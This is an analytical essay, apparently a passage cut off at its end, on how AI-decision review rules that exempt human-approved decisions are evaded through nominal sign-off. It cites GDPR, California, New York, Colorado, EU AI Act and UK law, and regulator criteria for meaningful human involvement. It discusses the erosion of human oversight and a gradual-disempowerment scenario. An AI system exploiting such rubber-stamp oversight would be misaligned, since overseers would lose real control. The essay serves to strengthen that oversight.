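# Review rules for AI decisions and the problem of nominal human sign-off

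## How a signature can stop a review from starting

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a state benefit or which patients need extra care. Often the system makes a recommendation, which becomes a decision when an employee approves it. That employee is usually called a "human in the loop", and lawmakers rely heavily on the idea. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms.

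A review rule requires an organisation to undergo an audit, carry out an impact assessment, file a report or halt a system once its AI decision-making meets a stated condition, called the trigger. Some rules are triggered when an AI system makes decisions without human approval. These rules have a weakness, because an organisation can keep the system, follow all its recommendations and still avoid the review by having someone sign off on the decisions. A recorded approval that has no real influence on the outcome is called a nominal sign-off.

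### The parts of a review rule

Besides a trigger and a consequence, a review rule needs a record that shows whether the organisation has met the trigger. This record is easy to overlook, but in practice log entries determine whether a review starts.

In an invented example, a benefits agency's AI system reads case files and produces 12,000 recommendations a week. A recommendation becomes a decision when one of ten employees, called approvers, signs off on it. Each approver has 30 hours a week for this work. A rule triggers an outside review when more than 1,000 decisions a week lack human approval, and the count comes from the agency's approval log.

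Without approvers, the agency's count would be twelve times the limit. If they sign every file, the count is zero, whether or not they read the files. The approvers have 300 hours between them, or 90 seconds a file. They could spend that time reading, or they could just click "approve" and open the next file. At five seconds a click, one approver could sign all 12,000 of the week's files in under 17 of her 30 hours. Even 11,000 signatures would keep the agency within the limit, because they would bring the count down to 1,000.

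### Three jobs for one signature

People write review rules that a few hours of clicking can switch off partly because they tend to confuse the different purposes a signature serves. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, slowing the system down and preserving a job. One person often fills several of these roles at once. Three purposes matter for a review rule: the sign-off can determine whether the rule applies, protect people from wrong recommendations, and determine who is responsible for the result.

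A human sign-off can determine whether a rule applies at all. In the US, Congress exempted certain software from the costly approval process for medical devices if it supports a health professional who can independently review its recommendations. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to the risk of sepsis, its team worked with regulators to make sure that the system qualified. This was proper, but Crootof and colleagues point out that the exemption depends on the designer's intention that a professional be involved, and that the decision process need not actually require one. They use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for keeping a person in the loop because a system with a person is less regulated. European data protection law creates a similar incentive by imposing extra duties on "solely automated" decisions.

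Human sign-off is supposed to catch mistakes. MIDAS, an automated system at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no employee involved. A later audit found an error rate of 93% in these cases. Where a person did review the case, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the unreviewed ones, so the gap between 93% and 44% doesn't reliably measure how much the reviewers helped. They probably did help, but they still missed many false accusations.

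The remaining job of human sign-off is to assign responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. The law does not always require those conditions. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship after its helmsmen failed to realise which station controlled the steering; the on-screen notice was too small. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* similarly argues that human reviewers in general carry responsibility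 for decisions without power over the process.

A signature can fail at any of its three jobs, but the loophole arises only when it serves as a gate. Suppose the benefits agency's approvals are worthless, but the rule requires a review of every system that issues more than 1,000 recommendations a week, whether or not an employee signs them. The approvals then serve only as a safeguard. They fail, but the review still takes place, and the reviewers may notice the failure. Similarly, if the signatures serve only to fix responsibility, the wrong employee may take the blame, but the review goes ahead. When the signature determines whether the rule applies, a worthless approval also prevents the review that might have revealed it was worthless.

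The gate is defensible if a competent person really examines each file, because an outside review then adds less and regulators have limited time. Crootof and colleagues note that regulatory arbitrage often appears where the person in the loop is meant to do something that regulators would otherwise have to do. But the rule requires only a signature, which the agency can produce in five seconds, not evidence that anyone examined the file.

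Green goes further, arguing that the vast majority of the research shows people unable to perform the oversight that policies require. As a result, he says, these policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. If he is right, exempting human-approved decisions is a mistake even when everyone acts sincerely. The case against the agency's rule needs only the weaker claim that some approvals are nominal and are counted like all the others.

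### Deliberate avoidance and honest decay

An organisation can adopt nominal sign-off deliberately. Its managers read the rule, see that signatures reduce the number of decisions subject to review, and appoint people to sign. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that critics of the UK's new data protection test, which asks whether a decision had "no meaningful human involvement", expect it to encourage token involvement. Organisations also seem to leave people out when involving them would bring stricter legal requirements. Crootof and colleagues write that YouTube purportedly automates copyright takedowns in part because involving a person would require a more demanding legal analysis. These examples show a motive, but they are little evidence of how many organisations act on it.

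The other route involves no bad intent. An agency sets up a real check, the work grows, and the check thins out until only the signature remains. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives this a simple form. Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the time one item takes at the required depth, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

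The benefits agency's ten approvers have 300 hours a week for review (C). If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the agency's review capacity, the number of decisions its approvers can properly examine in that time, is 1,200 a week. Suppose the agency began with 600 recommendations a week, and that number grew while the same ten people reviewed them.

| Recommendations a week | Time available per file | Share the approvers could properly examine | Decisions without approval on record |
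|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 minutes | all | 0 |
| 1,200 | 15 minutes | all | 0 |
| 2,400 | 7.5 minutes | half | 0 |
| 12,000 | 90 seconds | one tenth | 0 |

The last column is the same in every row. At 12,000 recommendations a week, at least 10,800 decisions go out without a proper check, more than ten times the number that should start a review.

Hiring helps for a while. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones overload by about 2.6 years (ln 2 divided by ln 1.3). Doubling it again adds the same delay but takes twice as many new hires. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he built the argument for fields such as patent examination and court filings, where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting easy. The argument applies only partly to a benefits agency, because the number of people who can claim a benefit is limited. But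 the agency can still multiply its workload by extending the system from one benefit to all of them.

There is some evidence from patent offices that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours allotted to each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The research didn't involve AI, so it is evidence only about time pressure. Review can suffer even when the files aren't hard to understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that in AI research, the volume of machine output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

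Automation bias and approval fatigue can make the decay worse than the arithmetic implies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking it, even when the advice is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Experience may not protect the approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contends that overseeing automated systems itself erodes the abilities it requires. Some people follow the machine's advice because they lack the time or skill to decide the individual case. Others, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), do so to minimise their own responsibility.

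The difference between avoidance and decay matters when drafting a rule because the natural fix for avoidance does nothing about decay. A clause that forbids organisations from adding approvers "for the purpose of evading review" would catch a manager whose email revealed that purpose, but not the agency in the table, where nobody ever had it. The two can also overlap. An agency that notices its checks have become empty, and that admitting it would start a review, has a reason to leave things as they are. From then on, the decay is hard to call honest, although the log looks the same as before.

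The log also can't show that a review was nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. They warn that a run of unchanged approvals may reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review. An agency whose reviewers never changed a decision might have excellent software and careful staff.

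### Many small delegations

In a single agency, the damage is limited. People wrongly lose benefits, and nobody investigates as early as the rule intended. The same defect matters more for safeguards against a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path to permanent human disempowerment without a disaster to set it off. Institutions hand over consequential authority, and people gradually lose meaningful influence until they have no realistic way to regain it. This process could consist of a very large number of routine decisions, such as whether to continue someone's housing allowance.

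A safeguard against it therefore has to register small delegations as they add up. A decision is delegated if the AI system settled its outcome, whoever signed it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. With a nominal sign-off, the authority moves to the system while the responsibility stays with the approver, and the log doesn't record the transfer. If forty agencies like the invented one each issued 12,000 signed decisions a week, a government that added up their reports would count 480,000 decisions, none of them recorded as delegated.

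The error is also always an undercount, and it is likely to be largest where organisations have handed over the most decisions. Having a person approve each case is the strongest form of control on paper, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that it degrades into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. High stakes do not reliably prevent rubber-stamping. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in an active conflict who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target.

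Not every signed recommendation is a step towards disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki state that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An approver who could refuse a recommendation, and would refuse a bad one, helps keep those options open. But the agency's rule does not distinguish her from a colleague who has stopped reading the recommendations.

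## Choosing what sets off a review

The benefits agency escapes review because the rule applies only to decisions that no human has signed. Other rules apply when an AI system's output carries enough weight in a decision, or to every decision of a certain type, such as those about benefits, no matter who signs them. The drafter's choice of trigger affects how easily an organisation can avoid the rule, and how many reviews it requires of organisations whose staff really do make the decisions.

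### When no person takes part

European law has used the absence of a person as a trigger since the 1970s. A French data protection law of 1978 barred public bodies and private firms from judging a person's behaviour based solely on an automated profile. The law left out the word "solely" for courts, so a court could not base a ruling on an automated profile even with a judge present. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the version with "solely", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept it.

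Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still take such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but they must then provide safeguards, which may include the right to have a human step in. The trigger works the same way as the agency's, although Article 22 restricts decisions rather than ordering an audit.

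An organisation can avoid a review rule that covers only automated decisions by adding a person to the process. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, a five-second click by a member of staff would take a decision outside that definition. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be meaningful, as the UK now does in Article 22A, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. But the organisation is the first to judge whether its own human involvement is meaningful.

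In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed a loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will meet their payment commitments, and lenders use these scores when they decide on loans. Article 22 might have covered neither SCHUFA nor the lender. SCHUFA could argue that it only produced a score and the lender made the decision, while the lender could argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because its own staff had made it.

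In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that the score itself is the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court saw a risk that companies would otherwise circumvent Article 22, according to passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It relied on the fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

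After the judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends somewhat less on whether a person took part and more on how much the output mattered, though the extent of the shift is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took its description of the bank's behaviour from the German court that had referred the case. A bank that often lent to people with low scores would be a different case, and the Court set no percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score. Its reasoning also concerned a gap in legal protection that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it.

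If the benefits agency bought its recommendations from a vendor and its approvers refused nearly everyone the vendor's system marked for refusal, the vendor might be making automated decisions under Article 22, even if the approvers signed each refusal. If the agency runs the system itself, there is no second company, and the agency can better argue that the recommendation is only preparation for the decision, although the claimant's position is the same in both cases.

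The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Digital rights groups, including EDRi (2026), objected, and the change then appeared to drop out of a draft compromise between member states, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The package has since split. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI half on 7 May, while the data protection half had followed a separate path. The outcome matters little for the design of a trigger, because the Commission's version would also have been limited to solely automated decisions.

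A trigger of this kind can cause a few needless reviews. Suppose the agency automatically renews 5,000 housing allowances a week because the claimants' circumstances haven't changed. Nobody loses money, but the number of unsigned decisions is five times the limit. The agency could avoid the review without helping anyone by paying someone to click through the renewals.

### California's law on dismissals

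California has just adopted the word "solely" too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies to discipline and dismissal at work from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to "rely solely" on an automated decision system for these decisions, but an employer can satisfy that wording by having a manager sign.

Some of the law still applies to the employer even with the signature. An employer who "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

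The rules on corroboration have the same weakness, because they let the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output. Suppose a warehouse's badge reader breaks and the software recommends dismissing a worker for repeated absence. A manager who checks the badge records will find the same absences and may confirm the dismissal in good faith. The law also accepts interviews with witnesses, such as the worker's colleagues, but it doesn't require her to go beyond the badge data.

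An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation whenever the employer used the system's output "to assist" in the decision. A later version, described in another California Legislature analysis, required the investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the output. The signed law keeps the narrower trigger but drops the investigation.

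The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the term. Employers will be tempted to say that the score was one factor among several. The law's burden of proof makes that harder and is worth copying. Once a claimant shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system, or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. That may be difficult for an employer with only a signature on file. It's hard to say how much this will deter employers, since the civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

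### When the output carries enough weight

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens when a rule depends on the weight an organisation gives to an AI system. Since July 2023 employers in the city have had to commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring and promotion tools for race and gender bias, and to publish the report. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this description if the employer does one of the following:

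- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Whether the law applies depends partly on how much influence an employer gives the model's score. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could therefore use identical models and have different legal duties. An employer that tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with the interview can argue that the law doesn't apply. That instruction is easy to write, and a job applicant can't see whether the recruiters follow it.

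For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the published audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They searched as determined job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

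An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, but it might also use no such tool, or have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, so the 5% figure isn't a compliance rate. The study lists seven possible explanations and calls the situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the missing report is a violation. Its sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, who mostly go into professional jobs.

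Employers have a reason to prefer the explanation that puts them outside the law's scope. The law sets no maximum level of bias, but publishing a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a system the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Some employers announced that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, although that isn't enough to exempt them from this law. Another employer published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

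More audits have appeared since. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 that employers had made public by early November 2024. It is hard to judge compliance from that number without knowing how many employers should have published one.

Weak enforcement is also part of the explanation, so the city's experience doesn't show that every trigger based on weight would fail. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive checking. In a group of 32 companies, the city had found one instance of non-compliance and the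 Comptroller's team found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). But relying on complaints suits this law badly, because applicants can't observe a tool's influence on the decision.

Colorado's threshold is much lower. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers systems that "materially influence" a consequential decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as an output that is "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and that affects the outcome. The definition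 lists recommending, scoring and ranking as ways to affect the outcome. The old law used the term "substantial factor", which was probably a higher threshold, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

An approver's signature would not exempt the benefits agency from the law, which covers eligibility for public benefits, because a recommendation that approvers nearly always follow is more than a trivial factor in the decision. The law would apply only if the agency also counted as "a person doing business in Colorado". Redesigning the software might help the agency more, since the law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review. If the system stopped recommending refusals and instead produced summaries that opened with every fact against the claimant, tired approvers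 might refuse the same people, and the agency could argue that it had only bought a summarising tool.

The trigger now leads to milder requirements than before. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* describes a shift away from impact assessments and towards notices, explanations and human review. Someone who loses a benefit is entitled to an explanation within 30 days, and may ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A low trigger is easier to defend when it leads to a letter than when it leads to an outside audit. Colorado also makes human review a duty for organisations the law covers, whereas the agency's rule uses it as grounds to exempt them.

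The EU's AI Act of 2024 considers first the type of decision and then how much the AI system influences it. The Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and attaches extensive duties to them. Article 6(3), as adopted, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, or carry out a preparatory task. It can also apply to systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions, provided they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

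That last phrase makes the exemption depend on the human approver again. A company could sell software that compares past benefit decisions, flags the unusual ones and suggests that caseworkers reopen them. The software may qualify for the exemption if caseworkers properly review each suggestion, but it shouldn't if they accept every suggestion unread. The company itself assesses whether the software qualifies, and must document that assessment before putting the software on the market, when no caseworker has reviewed anything. It is therefore judging the review it intends, much as the designers did in the medical device exemption that Crootof and colleagues describe.

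The Act narrows the exemption by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or behaviour. The benefits agency's system would very probably do this, so it would be high-risk regardless of the quality of the agency's approvals.

### When the type of decision is enough

A drafter who wants a rule to apply whether or not a human signs off can use Article 35 of the GDPR as a model. It requires a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, before certain kinds of processing begin, including a "systematic and extensive evaluation" of people, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't require the decisions to be based "solely" on automated processing. Older UK guidance, the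 ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, says the organisation must carry out the assessment even when a human's involvement means Article 22 doesn't apply. If the benefits agency's rule had taken its trigger from Article 35 instead of Article 22, the agency could not have avoided review by adding approvers.

The US government has a rule with a similar effect for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them and assess their impact. The memorandum is better as an example to copy than as a rule to rely on, because such documents change with the administration. M-25-21 replaced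 one that was about a year old.

The principal-basis test also depends partly on who decides. An agency can't avoid review just by having people approve each decision, but it can argue that the principal basis was the case file, which the approvers read alongside the recommendation. At 90 seconds a file, that argument would be weak, but refuting it would still require someone to examine the agency's working methods, which is most of what a review is for.

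Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions about people. Before launching a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels according to the possible harm. The duties increase with the level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The department must therefore do the assessment whether or not a person approves the system's decisions, and the result may lead it to add an approver.

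Organisations can still escape a rule of this type, but only by relabelling the decision. Colorado's list of consequential decisions leaves out certain activities related to fraud prevention. MIDAS, the Michigan system that wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud, made the kind of decisions one would want reviewed, yet its operators might have called them fraud prevention. Similarly, if the rule mentioned only refusals, the benefits agency could describe a stopped payment as a temporary hold. Such labels are at least easier to check than the influence of a score, because an outsider can ask whether the claimant got the money.

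The drawback is that some systems are reviewed unnecessarily. A department whose staff investigate every case and barely glance at the software's suggestion must still complete the Canadian questionnaire. That may take little work. If every such system faced a full outside audit, the burden would be considerable, and some departments would probably give up useful software to avoid it.

### The same agency under each trigger

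Imagine a second agency with the same system and the same 12,000 files a week, but with a hundred approvers instead of ten. Together they have 3,000 hours a week, enough to give each file the 15 minutes a proper check takes. Suppose they use the time well. Each version of the rule below starts a review if more than 1,000 decisions a week meet its condition.

| Condition | Ten approvers, 90 seconds a file | A hundred approvers, 15 minutes a file |
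|---|---|---|
| No human approval on record | no review | no review |
| AI output outweighs every other criterion, by the agency's own account | no review if the agency declares equal weights | no review if the agency declares equal weights |
| AI output is more than a trivial factor | review | review |
| Any benefit decision prepared with an AI system | review | review |

The two columns are identical, so none of these conditions separates the agency where people decide from the one where they only sign. A drafter who uses these conditions alone will either miss the agency with ten approvers or needlessly review the one with a hundred.

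The condition about a trivial factor could in theory distinguish the agencies. If the hundred approvers formed their own view of each file before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation might hardly affect the outcome. But it would still sway some close cases, and a cautious lawyer would advise the agency that the rule covered it. A test strict enough to exclude the second agency would depend, like New York's, on facts that only the agency knows.

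### Whether to exempt decisions that people really make

People who want an exemption for human decisions have a serious case, based partly on cost. When Newsom vetoed a broader version of the California law in 2025, he complained of "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). A rule that applies regardless of human involvement will cover many such tools unless the drafter limits it to serious decisions.

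Incentives are probably the more important part. The second agency's director has paid for ninety extra approvers. Under a rule based only on the type of decision, she gets the same review as a director who hired nobody. An exemption would reward her for hiring them, which the rule is supposed to encourage.

The rule must also account for the reviewers' own time. Naito's inequality applies to an outside review office as much as to a benefits agency. If the office can properly examine ten agencies a year and the rule sends it forty, it must either leave thirty waiting or give each a quarter of the attention it needs. With so little attention, the reviews would become nominal too. New York's experience is a warning, since the city overlooked most of the potential violations among just 32 companies.

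But an exemption saves this effort only if somebody can tell which agencies deserve it. If the proof is a signature or a promise about weights, both agencies can provide it. An unnecessary review also does less harm than a mistaken exemption. Suppose an outside review takes 600 hours of an agency's staff time. For the agency with a hundred approvers, that is a fifth of one week's approval hours. If the agency with ten approvers is exempted, at least 10,800 files a week go out without a proper check. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, those files contain about 216 mistakes a week until somebody looks.

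The strength of this argument depends on how common nominal sign-off is. If half of all agencies have the problem, reviewing every agency takes 1,200 staff hours for each bad case found. If one in a hundred has it, that rises to 60,000 hours, and the case for an exemption looks much stronger. Nobody seems to know the true share. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly can't do the oversight that policies expect of them, which suggests a high share. Someone who trusts professional staff more will estimate a lower one, and will disagree with Green about the exemption even if they agree on everything else.

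A drafter can reduce the disagreement by making organisations prove that they qualify for the exemption. The rule would cover every benefit decision prepared with an AI system. An agency that wanted to avoid the full review would have to show that its approvers really decide, and the burden of proof would rest on the agency, as it does on employers in California. As a short first step, each agency could report its weekly number of files, its approvers' weekly hours and the time a proper check takes. The agency with a hundred approvers could show 3,000 hours for 12,000 files. The agency with ten could not honestly show more than 300 hours, and would go straight to a full review.

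Having enough hours doesn't prove that anyone used them well, so passing this step can't be enough for the exemption. But the step would spare the outside office from spending weeks on an agency whose own figures already show that a proper check is impossible. The second director would also get some benefit from her ninety approvers, provided the rule specifies what they must do with each file for it to count as approved.

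## Defining what counts as human approval

The benefits agency's rule counts a file as approved once an employee has signed it. A drafter who wants to exempt decisions that people really make must say what the employee has to do before signing. To interpret the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, European data protection regulators likewise had to say when a person's part in a decision is too small to count.

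### The European guideline and the UK statute

In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines on Article 22. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes the main passage. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the system's output "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

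The word "fabricating" suggests deceit, but the guideline's example involves none, so the guideline would also cover an agency whose checks had become less thorough as its workload grew.

The UK has put a similar test into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

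The other three articles show why the definition matters. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C allows most other solely automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organisation that wrongly believes its staff are meaningfully involved will probably do none of this. Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use that power to settle whether five-second approvals count.

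The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The benefits agency's process would not count as entirely automated under this test, because its approvers have that opportunity 12,000 times a week. A drafter should therefore avoid the word "opportunity", because a button that approvers can press without thinking would satisfy it.

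### Five conditions

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists criteria for meaningful involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, and Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in the year. The ICO also plans to draw on the guidance for a statutory code of practice on AI, so anyone copying the draft's wording should check for a newer version.

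The ICO's criteria overlap with those of other regulators, and together they come down to five conditions:

- the approver has the authority to change the outcome;
- she is competent to judge both the case and the system's output;
- she has access to the underlying evidence and considers it;
- she acts before the decision takes effect;
- her involvement has an actual influence on results.

A reviewer may have authority in a job description but not in practice. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a report predicting whether an inmate will reoffend. The officer can't alter the prediction or the judge's decision on parole, so he adds no relevant human involvement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, describes a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. He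 sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to make changes in the system. The draft also cites research on Poland's employment services, where staff could correct an algorithm's results but rarely did, because they knew the system recorded every correction and they feared punishment.

Competence includes knowledge of both the subject and the algorithm. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional in the relevant specialty. The Dutch regulator also wants assessors to understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, and suggests asking whether they could make the decision without it. For people who know the subject but not the software, the regulator proposes a team with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

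The regulators' examples differ most in the evidence the reviewer uses. In one ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the clocking data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful human involvement. In a similar Dutch example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, but the assessor notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The Dutch assessor can therefore catch a mistake that the clocking data does not show. The ICO's manager may miss such a mistake, like the Californian manager who confirms a dismissal using records from a broken badge reader.

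The Dutch approach is the better model here. The final version, published in July 2025, also has assessors consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. However, the consultation draft warns that assessors bring their own biases to the extra information, and that asking people for more of it can burden them.

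California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, finalised in 2025, apply to businesses and take a similar approach to evidence. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. This definition covers authority, competence and evidence, but it doesn't separately require the analysis to come before the decision affects anyone. A benefits agency could borrow the definition but would need to add that requirement.

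The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while that person can still change it. Merely entering the data doesn't count, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before anyone decides a particular case. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has someone review a case only if the customer objects. That review comes too late to make the original decision a human one.

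A temporary measure can cause harm before the review begins. Suppose the benefits agency stops a payment on Monday and an approver reads the file on Thursday. She may restore the payment, but the claimant has already gone three days without it. A document on risk selection in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, lists a condition that would prevent this by allowing significant consequences to begin only after meaningful human intervention.

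Influence is the hardest condition to define. An approver who studies a file and agrees with a correct recommendation hasn't changed the result, but she has done her job. The test is whether she would have rejected the recommendation if the evidence had pointed the other way. A single file can't show that, yet the drafter has to classify individual decisions. The guideline's phrase about someone who "routinely" applies the output suggests a pattern across many decisions, whereas the ICO expects the person involved to apply its criteria every time she makes a decision about someone.

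The ICO explicitly says that ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. A benefits agency that carefully examined one file in ten couldn't claim that humans had decided the other nine.

### Where employers misjudged their own involvement

Employers can fail these conditions without realising it. On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published a report on automated recruitment, based on its engagement with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* compares what the employers said about their tools with evidence of how they used them.

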